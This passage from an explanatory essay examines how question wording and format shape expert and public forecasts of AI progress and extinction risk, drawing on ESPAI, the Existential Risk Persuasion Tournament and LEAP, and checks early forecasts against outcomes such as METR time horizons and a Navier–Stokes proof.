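| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
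| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. The two questions differ in several ways, so the random assignment shows that these differences together changed the answers, but not which of them did.

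Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Fear of a war or a collapse probably doesn't explain the later dates for FAOL, though. A person whose views matched the medians would see a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years if science isn't disrupted, but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years. If the two milestones are the same and disruption is the only reason for the difference, that person must think the chance of avoiding disruption is at most 20% (10% ÷ 50%). Few researchers can think that a major disruption of science in the next fifty years is at least 80% likely.

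The steps before the FAOL question are a more plausible cause. Respondents first said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and said when that would happen, before finally forecasting full automation. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read a one-sentence definition. The HLMI group did not go through these steps. Asking half of the FAOL group only the final question would show how much the earlier steps matter.

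The third possibility is that the questions mean different things to respondents. Grace's team tested draft questions on researchers, and from that experience they suspect that some people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have read FAOL as asking when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction. The jobs that respondents named as the last to go offer a partial check on the first idea. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and the arts and media with 39. Apart from healthcare, these are not jobs that people usually think of as manual, which counts against physical work as the main explanation. (The earlier question about AI researchers may have put computing in people's minds.)

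Respondents may also have read the FAOL question in more than one way. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought FAOL almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. Different readings of the question would produce this pattern, but real disagreement could too.

If some respondents did have adoption in mind, the gap partly reflects expectations about how quickly AI will spread through the economy, not what it will be able to do. ESPAI can't separate the two, so the FAOL date is poor evidence that researchers doubt the pace of AI capabilities. Another ESPAI question gives a result much closer to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would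 reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But this calculation ignores any acceleration, and reaching human level in one area is less than reaching it in all of them.

Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and one also gave the date for full automation of labour (FAOL). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had warned that the HLMI date was probably earlier than an estimate based on the whole survey would be.

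Adamczewski gives both questions equal weight, which produces a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. This is fairer than quoting only the earlier date if the two questions are versions of the same one. If they are about different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable", but thinks a combined figure is more useful than two that readers can choose between.

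Changing only the term may matter less. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about "human-level" instead of "high-level" machine intelligence. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), this group gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents. But the surveys were three years apart, so a change of opinion could have hidden an effect of the wording. When Zhang's team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again, their date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

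### Asking for a year or for a probability

The second test compares two question formats. The "fixed-probabilities" group gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the "fixed-years" group gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person kept the same format throughout. For HLMI the last period was 40 years, a mistake in the first survey that the team kept for consistency.

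In the 2023 survey, the fitted curves reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. The headline date of 2047 depends on the team's decision to give the two groups equal weight. They write that they don't know which format is more accurate.

The raw medians show the same doubling. The 10% and 50% points were both twice as far in the future for people who had to give a probability.

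Grace and colleagues also found later dates in the fixed-years format for questions other than HLMI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% put the 50% point at that date or earlier. The two formats gave closer results for the early stages of FAOL, with a 10% chance 40 years away in one and 50 years away in the other.

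Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group could type "never" or "infinity", which the team counted in 2023 as 100 million years, so being unable to answer "never" can't explain the group's earlier dates. Perhaps people who have to name a period readily think of small round numbers, while people who see a period of 10 or 20 years first think that nothing so dramatic will happen that soon. ESPAI wasn't designed to test such explanations.

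The survey by Dreksler and colleagues on whether AI systems could have experiences used the same two formats and seems to show a similar effect. The AI researchers' median probabilities were 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. A straight line between these reaches 50% in about 2071, two decades after 2050, the median date from those who gave years. The straight line is only a rough guide, because a curve that rose quickly at first would reach 50% earlier. Part of the difference may also come from the missing "never" option.

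### Versions of the extinction question

Wording had much less effect on answers to ESPAI's questions about extinction. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the 2023 results. Its bottom row shows the results for the worst of the five long-run outcomes of HLMI.

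| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing such an outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The version with a time limit got lower answers than the first, as it should. The version about control should also get lower answers, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, but its median was twice that of the first version. The four-point difference in the last column could be due to chance, since two random groups of this size will often differ by up to about five points even if the wording has no effect. In 2022, however, the medians were also 10% for the version about control and 5% for the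 first version. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

Everyone answered the question in the bottom row, so it isn't part of the randomised test. That question assumes HLMI, which should raise estimates of the risk, but respondents had to consider good outcomes at the same time, which may have lowered their estimates.

The headline finding that "between 38% and 51%" of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction therefore combines answers to four questions with somewhat different meanings. Whether a majority gave at least 10% depends on the question, but a majority gave at least 5% on all four.

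Another small change in wording made no difference to the answers. Grace's team gave some examples of AI safety research before asking whether society should give it higher priority, and in 2023 half of the respondents saw an additional example, about bias in AI systems. Support for safety research therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether people think of it as including this more familiar problem.

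### Percentages and odds

ESPAI's extinction questions all asked for percentages. In the public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a different format changed the answers enormously.

The tournament's researchers first asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, they first showed ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their answers in the form "1 in X".

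| Median chance by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The odds version came in a follow-up survey, so this isn't strictly a split-sample test. Some people may have dropped out or changed their minds between the surveys, but neither could plausibly change a median by a factor of 750,000.

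The real weakness is that the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. They used only two of the four possible combinations:

| | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| Odds | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The format alone could have caused the effect. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, for instance in election forecasts, so they may write 1% or 5% to mean "very unlikely". They see odds in lotteries, where "1 in 20" would seem high and "1 in a million" seems normal. But the examples could also have caused it, because people who have just read about lightning and presidents may choose a number of similar size. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, is close to the figure given for a newborn becoming president.

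Testing the two missing combinations of format and examples would help separate these explanations. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed such a test. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five or 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The second group should give higher estimates if the examples matter more than the format, and the first group should if the format matters more.

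Public estimates of extinction risk also varied in earlier surveys. *The case for reducing existential risk* describes four that Spencer Greenberg ran on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years was 1 in 10 million. Three replications produced higher medians, up to 1 in 100. Even in the survey with the highest median, 39% of respondents put the chance below 1 in 10,000. Most people probably have no number in mind for this risk until they are asked, so the questionnaire would easily influence their answers.

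### Are experts affected too?

If asking for odds instead of percentages changed AI researchers' answers as much as it changed the public's, their median of 5% would fall below 1 in 10 million, and ESPAI's best-known result would mean very little. Nobody seems to expect so large an effect, but people disagree about whether a smaller one would matter.

In the same discussion, a Forecasting Research Institute staff member wrote that the public result had surprised the team. Speaking personally, the staff member thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts had already formed opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, which at least shows that they didn't limit themselves to whole percentages.

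A commenter agreed that the effect would be smaller, but replied that an effect much smaller than a factor of nearly a million could still be large. Suppose that asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. Both risks would be tiny, and the disagreement between the groups, which the Forecasting Research Institute has spent years trying to explain, would almost vanish. These factors are invented, but no published result from the tournament rules them out.

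Grace gives several reasons for thinking that ESPAI's respondents mean roughly what they write:

- A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. These can hardly all be clumsy ways of writing one in a million, and it would be odd if only the answers around 5% were.
- Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of very advanced machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If the high estimates came from unfamiliarity with small probabilities, people should lower them as they learn more.
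- The tournament's result is a single, extreme finding, and even if it holds up, answers given as odds may be no more reliable than percentages.

The first of these is evidence against the idea that people round a tiny number up, but not against the idea that they have no number in mind. Someone whose only belief is "very unlikely, though I can't rule it out" may answer 5% because it looks small on a scale from 0 to 100. The third is weaker than it looks, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

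The second is the most convincing. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and a person who writes 10% or 30% probably doesn't mean "almost impossible". Answers between 1% and 5% are the most likely to fall if the format changed. So the finding that many AI researchers see a serious risk is more secure than the median of 5%, which is at the top of that range.

A direct test would take little extra work, because ESPAI already assigns its extinction questions at random and could ask one group for odds without giving any examples. Until someone runs such a test with experts, all their small probability estimates deserve caution. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's researchers, expressed similar caution in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said "We don't know how to elicit forecasts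 in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute has planned research on this problem. A comment on the plan, in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests measuring how well each forecaster handles small probabilities, then recalculating the tournament's results without those who handle them badly. It also favours comparative judgements. Forecasters might find it easier to say whether extinction is more or less likely than some familiar event than to give a number, although the choice of event could also anchor their answers.

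### Wording in surveys of opinion

Questions about attitudes have other problems. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critical review of how AI research uses surveys, lists three that are relevant to the polls about AI's future.

Some people agree with a statement whatever it says, perhaps because they are distracted or not very interested. In the UCL survey, 51% of AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. The survey could have tested how much of this was a habit of agreeing by giving half of the respondents the opposite statement, that it may never be built. If 51% really believe it is inevitable, few of that half should agree.

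The order of questions and answers also matters, because earlier questions can put ideas in people's minds. A poll that asks about cures for cancer before asking about AI's overall effect may get more hopeful answers than one that starts with job losses. Pollsters usually address this by randomising the order, which also lets them measure the effect.

The third problem is the framing of a questionnaire as a whole. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* gives the example of presenting AI as a trade-off between benefits and risks, which leaves out other ways of looking at it. Many of the best-known poll questions do this by asking whether people are more concerned or excited, or whether they expect more harm or good. These questions don't let respondents say that their main question is who will own the technology.

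A random split could also show how much a "not sure" option changes people's answers. This is hard to judge by comparing AP-NORC's and Pew's polls on the speed of AI, because they also differed in other ways. A random split needs a fairly large sample. If a pollster divides 2,000 people into two halves, chance alone will often produce a difference of up to about four points. A poll of that size can therefore detect the effect of a "not sure" option that attracts 16% of people, but not the effect of a slightly stronger adjective.

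How people describe AI may matter as well as how pollsters ask about it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on language that makes AI systems sound human. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material like what an ordinary person might find online, such as news features and explanations of the technology, and then answered again. The packets concentrated on risks because earlier research suggested that this kind of framing can shape how people see AI. Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, which gives some evidence of whether they had picked up the language.

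This design measures how far each person's opinion moves, which is more precise than comparing the averages of two groups. But people who remember their first answers may repeat them to seem consistent, so it could miss part of the effect. It also tests the influence of what people read, not the wording of the survey question, and a change in their answers could be a real change of mind.

A survey that asks only one version of a question can't detect the effect of its wording. If ESPAI had asked only about HLMI, the answers would not have shown that a similar question produces a date 69 years later. LEAP asked only one version of its scenario question, so its answers can't show whether the wording affected them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* cites the 750,000-fold difference in the institute's own earlier work as a reason to take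 the wording of that question seriously.

### What stays the same

Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, though not always. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Even the question format that produced later dates for HLMI gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Researchers clearly came to expect faster progress, but how much faster depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, HLMI moved one year earlier and FAOL moved 28 years later, so these surveys can't show whether researchers as a group became more or less optimistic about the pace of AI in that period.

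Researchers also disagree widely whichever question they answer. In the table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the low figure and 15% answered at or above the high figure.

| ESPAI 2023 | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

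Everyone in a given row saw the same question, so differences in wording can't explain the spread, although people may have understood the words differently. The high figure is about seven times the low one for the HLMI date and ten times for the FAOL date. Changing the question from HLMI to FAOL has a very large effect, but it multiplies the median by only three and a half, so researchers disagree about pace by more than the wording shifts their answers.

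Comparisons between groups can also hold when the question format changes. Dreksler's team asked AI researchers and the public to guess each other's forecasts of when AI systems would have experiences. Researchers thought the public expected this sooner than researchers did, and the public thought researchers expected it sooner than the public did. Both misjudgements appeared whether respondents guessed probabilities or years.

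In the tournament's survey of the public, the estimated risk of extinction from AI, relative to the risk from all causes, was fairly stable across question formats. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% of it when they answered in odds. People seem to have had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but hardly any idea of how large those dangers are.

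## Checking the forecasts against events

Split-sample tests show how much a question's wording changes the answers, but not which wording produces more accurate forecasts. Researchers can learn that only by waiting to see what happens. The outcomes also show whether respondents were too confident or not confident enough.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose three people, A, B and C, forecast the same ten events. A gives all ten the same chance, while B and C agree on which five are likely. Four of those five happen, and so does one of the others.

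| Forecaster | Chance given to the five likely events | Chance given to the other five | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| C | 99% | 1% | 0.20 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts are of little use because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. C separates them as well as B does but still scores worse, because C is overconfident. Nearly all of C's penalty comes from the two events that turned out contrary to forecast.

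Ten events are too few to judge a real person's forecasts. Someone who correctly gives each of five unrelated events an 80% chance will see exactly four of them happen only 41% of the time.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had known answers. These questions concerned nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

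Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to four results that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
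| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would make the whole set about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could have caused every error in the table. For the same reason, we can't tell from these results whether the superforecasters' ranges were too narrow or their best guesses were too low.

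Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts are therefore weaker evidence that they understood AI better.

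Individual participants of both kinds easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The overall scores therefore depend much more on how participants handled these questions than on whether they predicted the jump in AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

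### When is a Millennium Prize problem solved?

In 2025, respondents to LEAP's second wave estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

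OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, little more than a year later. Scientific American described it as only the second solution to any of the seven problems. On a plain reading, this was the event that the typical panellist had given a one-in-five chance of happening by the end of 2030, and it happened four years before that deadline.

LEAP's rules are narrower than the question's wording suggests. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the answer is "yes" only if, by the deadline, there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI has found a solution or that people have found one with substantial help from AI.

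The Clay institute has its own conditions for treating a problem as solved. The solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Mayland had read these conditions, which is why he put the chance for 2027 at almost nothing. For Navier–Stokes the two years can't end before September 2028. The only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, waited seven years for the institute's announcement, and a wait that long would now run to 2033. LEAP could then score its 2030 question as "no" even though the proof is correct. (LEAP's rule mentions a report that a solution has been found, not the award of a prize, so an early statement from Clay might be enough.)

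The table shows how the two forecasts for 2030 would score.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Median panellist, about 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Which forecast proves correct may depend on how quickly a committee acts. Mayland suggested that Clay's detailed rules might have kept the panel's forecasts low. If so, panellists expected AI to reach a solution earlier than their forecasts imply, and the proof is weaker evidence that they misjudged AI than it seems.

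The rule about help from AI could also cause trouble. If people say AI helped them, five mathematicians in the field must judge whether its contribution was original, important and one that people probably could not have made without it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. A judge who thought people were already close to a proof might doubt that the AI was necessary.

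Other forecasters also expected a longer wait. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and the question was stricter because it required the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

### The length of tasks AI can do

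LEAP's eighth wave included a question with a much closer deadline, about METR's measure of task length, the time horizon. METR fits a curve to each model's results to show how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'.

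Newer models have almost certainly passed it. Task lengths on METR's chart have recently doubled about every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update found exponential improvement continuing. If task lengths doubled every four months from 3.1 hours in May, they would reach about 12 hours at the end of December. If they doubled every seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, they would reach nearly 7 hours. Models would therefore reach eight hours between October 2026 and February 2027, while the median expert forecast 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

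These are extrapolations from rough measurements. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set contained too few long tasks. METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). LEAP's staff may therefore have to score a forecast about one set of tasks using results from another.

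*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The 3.1-hour horizon could therefore be anything from 1.3 to 7 hours. This matters less to LEAP's panellists, who were forecasting the number METR would publish, than to anyone who wants to know what AI can do in a working day.

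Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time-horizon scale is also uneven. For AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so a model's time horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Forecasters who expected growth to slow after about 30 minutes had a reasonable argument, but growth does not seem to have slowed.

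Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, said the forecast already looked "much too conservative" because a new model had reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than Cotra's range of about 15 to 40 hours. Nobody can tell from such imprecise measurements whether a forecaster's range was the right width.

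A correct benchmark forecast may also reveal little about AI's effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the 80% horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, unlike most office work. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

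### Milestones in ESPAI

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. The combined forecasts gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The clearest miss is the forecast for solving a Millennium Prize problem. Grace's team plotted it among the latest milestones, on a chart whose scale runs from about 2050 to 2150, but OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years after the survey.

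Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and fine-tune a language model without help. Both forecasts now look cautious, since leading models often finish day-long software tasks. It is hard to establish exactly when each task became feasible, because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task could meet that definition without any public demonstration.

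Researchers' forecasts haven't always moved earlier from one survey to the next. For 15 of 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates. Either the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about those tasks or the later ones were too pessimistic. Some of the tasks may already have been feasible, since Grace's team kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought AI had achieved it.

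The combined forecast also gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it has not arrived by the end of that year, the forecast will not have been wrong, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance. It would take many such forecasts with known outcomes to show whether 10% was the right figure.

### From benchmarks to extinction

Forecasters have learned most about the pace of AI capabilities, the first link in the chain, because questions about it are settled early. On most of the questions settled so far, they underestimated progress. This doesn't show that pace was the largest uncertainty, because most questions about later links are still open.

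Economic questions take longer to resolve, and the answers can still be imprecise. The background information for LEAP's question on the share of work hours that involve generative AI gave a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the same research put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the statistics for 2030 are equally imprecise, forecasts of 10% and 30% could both be defensible.

Self-driving taxis should provide an earlier test of how fast AI spreads. The median expert expected them to make up 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.3%, while Mayland expected 2.2%. He argued that AI capabilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because companies face new regulations in each city. If he is right, experts will have underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how soon people will use it, much as the tournament's participants were too hopeful about hydrogen.

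For extinction, waiting hardly helps. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the tournament's two median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, are equally likely to be right, and humanity reaches 2100. The experts had given survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so the observer's confidence in the superforecasters should rise to

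99.62 ÷ (99.62 + 97) ≈ 50.7%

Seventy-five years would have changed the observer's estimate by less than one percentage point, and if AI did cause extinction, nobody would be alive to check the forecasts.

There is no agreed measure of whether AI's long-run effects are good. LEAP's organisers say they will never score their question about the Technological Richter Scale because the answer is subjective.

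One way around this would be to trust the long-run views of people who do well on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with the tournament's data and found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about any long-term risk. The two kinds of forecast may need different skills, but the test could also have missed a real link between skill and beliefs about risk. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and when everyone performs about equally well, luck decides much of the ranking.

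The experts came closer on AI progress, but that alone doesn't show that their greater worry about AI deserves more trust. Someone can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether it will escape control, and in the tournament the most and least worried participants had made similar forecasts of near-term events.

The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. Some concern labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American output from software and information services, so they will test beliefs about AI's effects as well as its abilities. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
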